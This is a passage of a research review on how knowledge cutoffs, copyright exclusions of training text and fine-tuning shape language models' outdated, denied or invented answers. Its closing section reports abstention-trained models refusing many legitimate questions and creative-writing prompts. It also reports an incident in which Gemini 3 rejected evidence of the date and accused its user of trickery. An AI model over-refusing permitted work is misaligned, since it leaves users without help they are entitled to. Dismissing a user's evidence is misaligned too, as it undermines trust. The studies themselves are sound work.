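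The measured date also depends on the kind of fact. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tests models for financial backtesting, in which analysts check how a strategy would have performed on past data. On its questions, Llama 3.3's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021. That was ten quarters before the stated cutoff and more than two years before the last drop on the news questions. Pęzik and colleagues had chosen stories that an average of ten outlets covered, so their questions probably concerned facts that appeared many more times in the training text.

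### Outdated answers, denials and invented accounts

When asked about an event after its training cutoff, a model that does not abstain may give an outdated answer, deny that the event happened, or invent an account of it, depending partly on how the question is worded. Asking who won the most recent election tends to produce an outdated answer. The question "How did the army capture the president?" assumes that the capture happened, so a model that answers has to reject the premise or make up details.

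Van Adrichem and colleagues counted responses to questions of the first kind. They chose 18 facts that change over time, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics and the latest winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, and worded each in three ways. They tested two sizes of OLMo2, each before and after fine-tuning, and sorted the responses by hand. They called an answer current if it was right as of the training cutoff in 2023.

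The base models gave a real but outdated answer to 81% of the prompts, a current one to 4%, and an invented one to 15%. They never abstained. After fine-tuning, the models gave a current answer to 25% of the prompts, invented an answer to 5%, and abstained on 54%.

All the current answers dated from before the cutoff, so missing text only partly explains the outdated answers. A 2018 article that calls PyeongChang the latest host of the Winter Olympics was correct at the time, and it stays in the training text alongside articles about Beijing in 2022. Unless the model connects each statement with its date, it can easily give the older answer because more text supports that answer.

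Advice can also contain outdated information without mentioning a date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers required action. The model relied on older, less protective US thresholds, although the European Union had made 15 its limit in February 2024. The model gave no sign that its information might be out of date.

Neither study counts denials separately, but models differed widely in how often they abstained on the news questions about events after their cutoffs. GPT-4o abstained on 99% of these questions and gpt-oss-120b on 32%. The smallest Gemma 3 model in the test, with 4 billion parameters, abstained on only 13% and scored an average of 0.14 out of 2. At most 14% of its responses can have earned any credit, so at least 73% must have been wrong answers. Some of these may have been denials or outdated answers rather than invented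 ones.

Results from two related models suggest that later training accounts for much of this variation. Mistral Small 3.2 answered only 15 of the questions about 2025, all incorrectly. A Polish group had continued training the same model on more text, and their version scored zero on 81% of 252 questions about events after its cutoff. It got full marks on 8%, which Pęzik and colleagues attribute to guessing and grading errors.

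When a model denies that a recent event happened, its answer is hard to grade automatically. The boxer George Foreman died on March 21, 2025. If a model that doesn't know this is asked when he died and says he is still alive, the grading model may accept the answer as plausible, because it may not know about the death either.

Another experiment by van Adrichem and colleagues may help to explain invented accounts. They gave the OLMo2 models phrases that named an event without its year, such as "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to the 2028 Games. The models mostly continued in the past tense, as if the event had already happened, and this tendency was stronger after fine-tuning. Continuing a sentence this way requires details the model does not have.

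### Two incidents and the role of search

US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a search product built on language models, said that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation.

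*Wired* called these answers expected behavior, since the training text for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) disagreed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Both products could search the web, but chatbots decide automatically whether a question needs a search. When researchers at Columbia's Tow Center repeated *Wired*'s question on January 5, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR concluded that the first answer was wrong because ChatGPT had not searched.

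This is the most likely explanation, but the second test does not prove it. Far more coverage was available by January 5, and an early search might have returned mostly older pages. Perplexity's spokesperson instead attributed its answer to the system flagging the question as "likely fraud" and using less computation on it.

In another case, search was definitely off. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. Its pretraining text ended in 2024. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’ after refusing to believe it was 2025* reports that the model's replies kept giving the year as 2024 and included accusations that Karpathy was tricking it, even after he gave it news articles and screenshots of search results. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that its replies gave the correct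 date once it had internet access. Because the prompt already contained correct evidence of the date, a lack of information doesn't fully explain the error.

### Why a model may not know the date

A model's parameters normally stay the same after release, so they contain no information about how much time has passed since then. The application has to supply the date, either through a tool such as search or in the system prompt, a set of instructions that users usually don't see. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in the consumer app but not on Google's site for developers. Another user explained that the app's models had tools for looking up the date.

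Without such help, a model's answer depends largely on its fine-tuning examples. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked models for the current year with ten prompts. The smaller OLMo2 base model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning, it always answered 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data. When the researchers removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model consistently answered 2021. When they added 200 to the years in the examples, it answered 2223.

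Stating a year in the prompt changes the year a model gives when asked, but has less effect on its verb tenses. Researchers fine-tuned a model with the system prompt "The current year is 2023", then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250. The model gave the stated year 94.6% of the time. But the year when it switched from past to present tense matched the stated year only 1.7% of the time, and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Larger models showed a similar difference. Qwen3.5, with 27 billion parameters, always gave the stated year, but its verb tenses matched that year only 53% of the time.

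The experiment did not test whether a stated date makes factual answers more current. A stated date cannot supply missing facts. It could help a model identify questions about a period its training data does not cover, but only if the model also has a good estimate of its own cutoff.

Training text rarely states a model's own cutoff, because people wrote the text before the model existed, but it does contain statements by and about earlier chatbots. OpenAI gives September 2021 as the cutoff for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Both gpt-oss models and OpenChat 3.5, which comes from another developer, gave the same month as their cutoff, although all three were trained on later text. The models may have learned this date from ChatGPT's answers, though Pęzik and colleagues suggest that post-training may have made gpt-oss too cautious.

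A wrong estimate can cause errors in either direction. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, two Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts, but their accuracy was only 36% to 37%, compared with 27% for guessing. GPT-5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to know far fewer facts than they could answer correctly. A model can also deny events from before its cutoff. Google's documentation gave June 2025 as the cutoff for its image model Nano Banana, but when the programmer Simon Willison asked it in September 2025 for key events of December 2024, it answered that the date was in the future.

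## What models lose when copyrighted text is left out

Training text can lack a fact published long before the cutoff because the developer left out the pages that state it, often for copyright reasons. Copyright protects the wording of a text but not the facts in it. A newspaper can stop others from copying its obituary of a local judge, but not from writing down the judge's birthday. A model will therefore lack the birthday only if no text that the developer can use states it.

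Facts that appear in few documents are most at risk. If a developer removes a random 8% of documents, a fact that appears in only one has an 8% chance of disappearing. With two copies the chance falls to 0.64%, and with three to about 0.05%. Real removals are not random, though. If only news sites reported the judge's death and all of them block AI crawlers, the birthday may disappear no matter how many copies there were. A fact that survives in fewer copies is also harder to learn, because models need repeated exposure.

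### Opt-outs, open licenses and withdrawn books

Developers collect much of their text with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, which names the crawlers and the pages they should not fetch. A newspaper can block GPTBot to keep its articles out of OpenAI's training text, and CCBot to keep them out of the Common Crawl archive.

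Crawlers can ignore the file, but European law gives it some force. Lawenda (2026) explains in *Who sets the consent signal?* that the European Union lets developers mine text they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has opted out in machine-readable form. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect these opt-outs.

Common Crawl checks robots.txt only when it visits a page, so its older crawls still contain articles from newspapers that block it today. *Apertus* (2025), which introduces an open family of models, describes removing older text from sites that later blocked AI crawlers.

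US courts are deciding whether training on copyrighted text is fair use, a legal doctrine that allows some copying without the copyright holder's permission. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (*Rio Times*, 2026) reports that two California judges sided with AI companies on fair use in June 2025, and that Anthropic settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance, 2026) reports that the combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026.

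Some developers avoid the question by using only text that anyone may reuse. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources. They accepted works in the public domain and works whose licenses allow any use, including commercial use. These rules allowed Wikipedia, US court decisions, books published in the United States before 1929 and many research papers, but excluded most modern books and newspapers. They also dropped sources with unreliable license labels, because people often repost a work under an open license that its owner never granted.

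Text can also disappear when a whole collection goes offline. Books3, which contained about 196,000 books from a pirate library, is no longer publicly available because of copyright restrictions. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) notes that RedPajama, an open collection of training text, also no longer includes its copyrighted books. Withdrawing a collection stops new developers from getting it but doesn't remove what existing models learned from it.

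A paywall doesn't guarantee that a text is missing from the training data either. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss tested whether OpenAI's models recognized text from 34 books by O'Reilly Media, which O'Reilly founded. GPT-4o scored 82% on paywalled text, on a measure where 50% is chance, which suggests that it had trained on some of these books.

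### How much text publishers have closed off

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that contributed to three open training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. It used archived robots.txt files to estimate how much of each collection came from sites that had since fully blocked at least one of the crawlers that supply AI developers. The share rose from about 1% of tokens in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. Among the sites that contributed the most text, it rose within a year from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. For news sites in that group, it rose from 3% to nearly 45%.

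These figures overstate what any one developer has to leave out, because a site counted as restricted if it blocked even one crawler. Among the largest sources of C4, sites that blocked OpenAI accounted for 25.9% of tokens, and sites that blocked Meta for only 4.1%. Licensing deals add to these differences, since some news outlets block every major AI crawler except the one run by a company that pays them. Terms of service were much more restrictive, limiting the use of 45% to 55% of all tokens, but most crawlers ignore them.

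Later studies counted websites instead of tokens. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 10.6% of the top million sites fully blocked GPTBot in August and September 2025, and 9.5% blocked CCBot. In October 2026, Lawenda checked 3.4 million sites in five countries and found opt-outs on 0.7% of German sites and 3.8% of Czech ones, with the rates for Poland, Slovakia and Hungary in between.

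Most of these sites are small, and the lists came from Common Crawl, which omits sites that block its crawler, so the lower rates do not show that publishers have changed their minds. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, which includes sites that block the crawler, 4.3% of sites opted out. Many owners never chose to opt out. On the Czech list, 78% of opt-outs came from the default settings of shop platforms and hosting providers. A small shop's opt-out probably removes few facts that anyone would ask a chatbot about, while a newspaper's may remove thousands.

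Reliable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than unreliable ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites, and found that 60.0% of the reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. If developers respect these blocks, falsehoods may make up a larger share of the news text that remains. A model could then repeat more of other people's false claims, which is a different problem from inventing its own.

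### Training with and without the blocked sites

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compares models that differ only in their training text. The researchers started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and made a second version without sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which left 8% fewer tokens. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version.

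Over ten standard tests, the model trained on the full text averaged 42.5% and the model trained on the filtered text averaged 42.8%. Without Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the full-text model was ahead by 0.3 points. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, both models scored 32.0%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Models this weak have little knowledge to lose, so a larger model might show a larger gap.

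Removing another 1,158 news publishers, about 4% of the remaining tokens, barely changed the results. Fan and colleagues attribute this to other websites that republish news or report the same facts. They found that documents sharing a run of 50 tokens with a *New York Times* article made up 0.354% of the full collection and still 0.267% of the filtered one. For example, a *Times* report about a quantum computing laboratory linked to Google and NASA survived on an unrelated website. Their search could find only copied wording, so it missed pages that reported the same facts in other words.

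The researchers also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about details in *Times* articles. The model trained on the full text got 28.9% right, and the one trained on the filtered text got 27.5%. They conclude that a model loses specific knowledge when the articles are left out. But with 1,000 questions, a gap of 1.4 points could easily be due to chance, and both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens of permitted text scored 30.2%, higher than the model trained on 100 billion tokens that included the *Times*.

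The questions may depend less on the articles than the researchers intended. GPT-4o answered 89.8% correctly without the articles. It may have trained on the *Times*, learned the facts elsewhere or ruled out implausible options.

The loss was clearest in medicine. The researchers took a model that had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without blocked medical sites such as WebMD and JAMA Network. Including these sites raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions from biomedical papers, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a test of health and science claims. In a shorter version of the experiment, including them lowered the first score by 0.4 points and raised the second by 0.6. A loss is plausible because specialized facts have fewer copies elsewhere, but the evidence is mainly two small gains in one training run.

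### Models trained on openly licensed text

Training only on openly licensed text excludes far more than respecting opt-outs does. Kandpal and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on equal amounts of text from different collections. The model trained on their openly licensed collection scored higher on MMLU and on ARC, a test of school science, than one trained on FineWeb, a large collection of ordinary web text. It did clearly worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense. They suggest that their collection has too little text of the kind found in personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sports.

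Comma, a model with seven billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, beat models of similar size and training, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. Models trained this way have an advantage on exams like MMLU, because open textbooks, research papers and encyclopedias repeat textbook facts many times. None of the tests covered the plot of a recent novel or a story in a local newspaper, where the losses should be greatest.

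*Mimir* (2026) describes two models trained on text that their developers could use under an open license, an agreement or the EU's exception for research institutions, and acknowledges that the models' "factual knowledge is limited". Copyright restrictions are only one possible reason, since both models also have fewer than two billion parameters and were not trained on broad collections of web text.

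### Norwegian books and newspapers

de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, had access to something most researchers lack, nearly every book published in Norwegian. The Norwegian government had asked the National Library for evidence on how to compensate authors. With the consent of rightholders, the researchers trained models with seven billion parameters with and without publishers' books and newspapers. The world knowledge score in the table comes from quiz and science questions, and the total adds up scores for nine skills.

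| Training text | World knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Without publishers' material | 41.1 | 414.0 |
| With publishers' material | 43.4 | 441.8 |
| Without it, then extra training on newspapers | 41.6 | 440.4 |
| Without it, then extra training on nonfiction books | 41.1 | 427.4 |
| Without it, then extra training on fiction | 39.7 | 408.2 |
| Mistral 7B, further trained without publishers' material | 53.3 | 480.3 |
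| Mistral 7B, further trained with publishers' material | 51.5 | 483.0 |

Including the publishers' material raised the total by 6.7%, but most of the gain came from summarization, sentiment analysis and Norwegian grammar and usage. World knowledge rose by only 2.3 points, and the protected works may not account for all of that. The larger collection had 42 billion more words, but about 15 billion of them were other text, mostly in foreign languages, which the researchers added to keep the balance of languages the same.

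Extra training on 12 billion words of nonfiction books left scores on world-knowledge quizzes unchanged. The questions may ask about facts that web pages already repeat, which would explain the result even if books are an important source of facts. No comparison model received the same amount of extra training on permitted text, so the effect of each type of text is uncertain.

When de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, an existing model, adding the protected works lowered its world knowledge score by 1.8 points. They suggest that Mistral may already have been trained on similar text, or that more data helps less when a model has already been trained on a great deal. They could not check because Mistral's developers have not published their training data.

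### Whether pirated books taught models their contents

Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, tested commercial models on 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3. They picked up to 100 short passages from each book, each containing one name, then hid the name and asked the model to supply it. For example, in a passage from *The Lightning Thief*, someone "pulled his feet up onto the branch", and the right answer is Grover.

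The researchers used books' publication years to estimate how inclusion in Books3 affects a model's accuracy. Simply comparing books inside and outside Books3 would be misleading, because pirates may prefer popular books that models know anyway. Books3 has many books from the early 2010s and few from after 2018, so similar books from different years can have very different chances of being in it. The researchers estimated that a book from a year that supplied 7% of Books3 was about 46 percentage points more likely to be included than one from a year that supplied 1%. If GPT-4o's accuracy is 1.07 points higher for books from the 7% year, inclusion itself raises accuracy by 1.07/0.46, or about 2.3 points.

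That is the effect they found for GPT-4o, which got 11% of the names right on average. The effect was 2.8 points for GPT-3.5 and between 1.0 and 1.3 points for Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the larger Llama model. The smallest Llama model showed no measurable effect. Inclusion helped more with obscure books than with popular ones, as one would expect if reviews and summaries repeat the contents of well-known books. The estimated effect was negative for the most popular books, and the researchers could not explain why.

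The method assumes that, once popularity is taken into account, the year of publication affects accuracy only through Books3. This is doubtful for GPT-3.5, because the sample includes books from 2022 and 2023, after that model's stated cutoff, and it would have done badly on them whether or not Books3 existed. The effect of full text might also be larger than the estimate. The researchers got all the books from Library Genesis, another pirate library, and a developer who trained on that library would have had the books outside Books3 too.

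*Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, a critique of the study, argues that filling in a name measures memory of a particular text and reveals almost nothing about how useful a model is. That objection matters less here because the question is what models remember. But the test is also a poor measure of factual recall, since a model might complete the sentence about Grover and still fail an ordinary question about the character.

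### Refusing to quote a text that the model remembers

Many chatbots refuse to reproduce long passages from copyrighted works, and Jia and Nagaraj left the titles out of their prompts partly to avoid such restrictions. A chatbot that refuses to give the first page of a novel may still have the text in its model's parameters.

Open models make this easier to check because researchers can examine the probabilities they assign to a book's words. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports large differences across books and models. The extractable share of Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* was 5.5% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 0.6% for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. For Junot Díaz's *Drown*, it was at most 0.4% for any of the 14 models listed.

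These percentages measure stored wording, and a model can know a book's facts without it. Reviews of *The Lightning Thief* mention that Grover is a satyr, so a model could learn this without training on the novel. Asking about the fact is therefore a better test of whether the model knows it than asking for the text. If the model answers that Grover is a satyr but refuses to recite the chapter that reveals it, it knows the fact and is refusing only to reproduce the wording. If it answers incorrectly, it may lack the fact or may have failed to recall it.

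### Whether missing text leads to invented answers

None of these comparisons measured how often a model makes up an answer when it could have abstained. Fan and colleagues, Kandpal and colleagues, and de la Rosa and colleagues tested knowledge mainly with multiple-choice questions. A model that doesn't know the fact still picks one of the choices, so the score cannot show whether it would have invented an answer to an open question.

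The Norwegian study tested truthfulness, but only on common misconceptions, which a model can learn from its training text. The researchers combined this test with one of social bias, and the combined score was slightly worse with the publishers' material (51.0) than without it (53.5). The result has little bearing on invented birthdays or book titles.

Jia and Nagaraj asked models to write a name themselves, but told them, "You must make a guess, even if you are uncertain." A model that followed this instruction always gave a name, right or wrong. For GPT-4o, having a book in Books3 therefore replaced a wrong name with the right one in about two cases out of 100. Without the instruction, the model might have declined to answer in many of the other cases.

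In its lawsuit, the *New York Times* accuses OpenAI's chatbot of reproducing its articles word for word and of attributing invented articles to the newspaper. Because the newspaper alleges that OpenAI trained on its articles, the inventions are not evidence of what models lose when copyrighted text is left out.

The case that leaving out protected works leads models to fabricate more is therefore indirect. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies to support the view that models fabricate more about a concept the rarer it is in their training text, and leaving out these works makes some facts rarer. But post-training can matter more than rarity, as the contrast between GPT-4.1 and the more cautious small versions of GPT-5 suggests.

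Kalai and Vempala's theory cannot estimate this loss, because it assumes that questions come from the same source as the training text. If a developer removes every newspaper, the singletons in the remaining text indicate how many facts are missing about the subjects that encyclopedias and court decisions cover, but not how many facts only the newspapers had.

A direct test would compare two models, one trained with a publisher's articles and one without. Researchers would give both the same post-training and ask them open-ended questions about facts that appear only in those articles. The model trained without the articles should get fewer answers right, and its other responses would show whether it declines to answer or invents one.

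## Fine-tuning experiments on answers a model does not know

In a lecture at Berkeley on April 19, 2023, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to invent answers. Berkeley News introduces the lecture in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

### Schulman's hypothesis

People write many of the example answers used in fine-tuning, and the model learns to imitate them. The Decoder, an online magazine, reports two of Schulman's illustrations. If the model already knows that *Star Wars* is science fiction, an example question about the film's genre teaches it to state what it knows. But if its pretraining text never named the spin-off film about Han Solo, an example with the correct answer, "Solo", teaches it to give an answer it could only have guessed, and it may learn to guess on other questions too.

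The people who write the answers can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts a particular model has stored. Training a model on a stronger model's answers creates the same mismatch, and Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would fabricate more. Leo Gao had similarly argued in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) that a model imitating a better-informed person has to guess what only the person knew, and then act as confidently as the person did.

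Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that a model might just memorize an answer it didn't know, which does little harm unless it also learns from such examples to answer other questions without knowing the answers. One reader objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper had found fewer hallucinations after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model. This doesn't refute Schulman's hypothesis, which concerns only unknown answers, because real fine-tuning sets mix known and unknown ones. A proper test has to vary the share of unknown answers and keep everything else the same.

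### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran this test on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model from 2023. They used questions about Wikidata facts, such as where a place is or who founded an organization. They gave the model each question in ten prompts, each beginning with a different set of four example questions. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers drawn with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question.

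| Category | Definition | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer right with all ten sets | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer right with some sets | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most probable answer never right, but a random one sometimes | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer right | 36% |

The researchers then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They trained the model for up to 50 passes and tested it on questions outside these sets, so it had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

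The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes, when the model had learned most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference. With further training, the model learned them too, and its test accuracy fell. A simple formula explains 86% of the variation in accuracy:

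accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

Here *K* is the number of known examples the model has learned divided by the size of the whole set, and *U* is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half of the set is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy for such a set fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that were not in the training set, although the effect was less than half as large, so learning where an unfamiliar place is could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

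The model lost many facts it had recalled easily. When it was trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. When it was trained only on highly known facts, its accuracy on those questions was 98.4% after 50 passes.

However, training on maybe-known facts, which the model has stored but does not reliably recall, worked better than training only on highly known ones. The model trained on maybe-known facts did almost as well on highly known test questions and much better on maybe-known ones, with 69.9% right instead of 60.1%. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model needs maybe-known examples to handle less certain facts correctly. Fine-tuning on these examples probably improves recall without adding new knowledge. A developer who removed every example that the model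 sometimes got wrong would lose this benefit.

These results show that learning unknown answers harms a model, but they only partly test Schulman's hypothesis. The model answered every question at every stage, so the researchers could measure how many correct answers it lost but not whether it had become less likely to abstain.

### The default answer to an unfamiliar question

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model answers when it doesn't know the fact. They propose that a model can reduce its training loss on unfamiliar questions by learning which answers tend to go with such questions, without learning the answer to each one. The best guess of this kind is the single probability distribution *P*(*y*) that minimizes the total loss over all the unfamiliar examples, whatever each question asks.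 In supervised fine-tuning, this is the distribution of answers in those examples. The model then falls back on it when a new question is unfamiliar.

Suppose a fine-tuning set has only four questions. The model knows the answers to the first two, and the other two ask for the birthdays of private people it has never read about. The developer can label them in three ways:

| Training question | True answers | Unfamiliar ones relabelled | Two relabelled at random |
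|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *Hamlet*? | Shakespeare | Shakespeare | I don't know |
| What is the capital of France? | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| When is the judge's birthday? | 3 March | I don't know | I don't know |
| When is the nurse's birthday? | 9 October | I don't know | 9 October |
| *Default for another stranger* | *A date* | *I don't know* | *Either* |

Training on the true answers teaches the model to answer unfamiliar questions with a date, while training on the second set of labels teaches it to answer them with "I don't know". The third set has just as many "I don't know" labels, but they are unrelated to what the model knows, so it may learn to say "I don't know" about Shakespeare as readily as about someone unfamiliar.

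Kang and colleagues tested all three kinds of labelling on trivia questions, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 (2023). As test questions became less familiar, the model trained on true answers gave more wrong answers, while the model trained on relabelled unfamiliar questions abstained more. The model trained on random relabelling abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. For a multiple-choice test, they built a training set in which the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions moved towards half B and half C, even though all four letters were equally common among the familiar training examples.

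Relabelling unfamiliar questions has become a standard method, known as R-tuning. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes it as finding the questions a model gets wrong, then fine-tuning the model to answer them with "I don't know" or a similar phrase.

### Replications on newer models

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the first experiment on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other well-known facts rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. It stayed high when the training set contained only known facts. The drop was smaller with 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, from 82.0% for the base model to 79.5%.

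In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on questions about invented people. They mainly used a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and confirmed key results on models with up to 32 billion. They first taught the model about some of the people through further pretraining and left the others unknown. When all the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as university major, concerned unknown people, accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by more than half. Replacing a small share of the questions with ones about unknown people did much less harm if the remaining questions about known people stayed in the set. When the researchers removed those remaining questions, even a few about unknown people were very damaging. The overall share of unknown facts therefore matters less than whether some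 type of question has only unknown answers.

In the closest test of Schulman's hypothesis, *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) took a public set of real instructions with human-written answers and split each answer into separate claims. They checked whether the base model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, could recall each claim when asked about it in five different ways. They then built three training sets with the same prompts, each containing 302 refusals and 1,777 answers. Only the factual claims in the answers differed. They asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

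| Known claims in training answers | People the model declined to describe | Claims supported by Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The same number of refusals taught one model to abstain often and the others to abstain hardly at all. Schulman's argument predicts this, since the other models also learned to make claims they could not recall. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the answers with only known claims contained more claims on average (16.5 instead of 12.6), and it covers only one base model. But if the result holds more widely, removing half of the unknown claims from a training set may achieve very little.

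### A habit of guessing or damage to stored facts

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations for the errors. Fine-tuning may teach a habit of guessing, the model may run out of room for facts, or new facts may interfere with similar ones already stored. To tell these apart, they taught models a set of invented places and the country each belonged to. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. A habit of guessing or a lack of room should cause equally many errors with both kinds of name.

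Accuracy on real facts fell by 39 points when the model learned a million city-like names, but never by more than four when it learned codes, however many it learned. The researchers also tested two mixtures, made by replacing parts of the city-like names with pieces of code. With 10,000 facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for the two mixtures, and 10.3 for the most city-like names.

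They explain this with a simple model of memory in which each name has an internal representation, a list of numbers *k*. Learning a new fact about name *j* changes the score of a possible answer about an older name *h* by

change = η × *a* × (*k*ⱼ · *k*ₕ)

where η is the size of the training step and *a* depends on the answers involved. The product in brackets measures how much the two representations overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also makes "Greece" a more likely answer for Milan, while learning the same about a random code has almost no effect on Milan.

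A method called self-distillation can prevent most of the damage. It adds a penalty when the model's answer probabilities move away from those of an earlier version. This reduced the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to two, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Updating only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones.

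Kaplan and colleagues make a strong case that interference is the main reason models get wrong what they used to get right. However, they measured the damage only on facts the model had known well, so their experiment cannot rule out a habit of guessing on questions it could never answer. Kang and colleagues' theory is about those questions, and does not predict errors on facts the model once knew. The two explanations therefore mostly cover different errors. Only errors on questions the model could never answer count as fabrication here, because a model that forgets where Milan is once knew it.

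"Forgets" may also be too strong a word. Dang and colleagues restored most of the lost accuracy by ending the training with a small batch of known examples, and this helped even with attributes that the batch did not cover. The facts must still have been in the parameters, but the model had failed to recall them. The researchers found that training on unknown facts reduced the model's attention to a person's name, which gave the rest of the question more influence. A model that barely uses the name can only give an answer that suits the question in general, which is much like a blind guess, so the two explanations may be more similar than they look.

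### The cost of teaching abstention

Gekhman and colleagues also tried relabelling. In a training set that was half unknown, they changed every unknown answer to "I don't know". Their figures imply the following results over all test questions:

| Training labels and duration | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, best stopping point | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know", best stopping point | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
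| True answers, 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know", 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Relabelling removed more than half of the wrong answers, but at the best stopping point it also lowered the share of right answers by 6.7 points. It prevented about five wrong answers there for each right one lost, which is worthwhile for medical questions but perhaps not for a pub quiz.

Becker and colleagues' main method removes unknown claims from training answers and substitutes a refusal if too little is left. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it reduced unsupported claims in the 500 biographies from about 9,000 to 2,000, but it also reduced supported claims from 5,061 to 2,561. The model trained this way declined to describe 252 of the people, and the ordinary model had made false claims about nearly all of them.

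The model was less selective on a test that mixes real questions with versions containing made-up concepts. It refused 79% of the made-up questions, up from 51% with ordinary fine-tuning. The published scores imply that it also refused about 47% of the real ones, up from 24%. Some of those refusals may have been correct, since a model with 4 billion parameters will lack the answers to many real questions. That explanation doesn't apply to another test, in which it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

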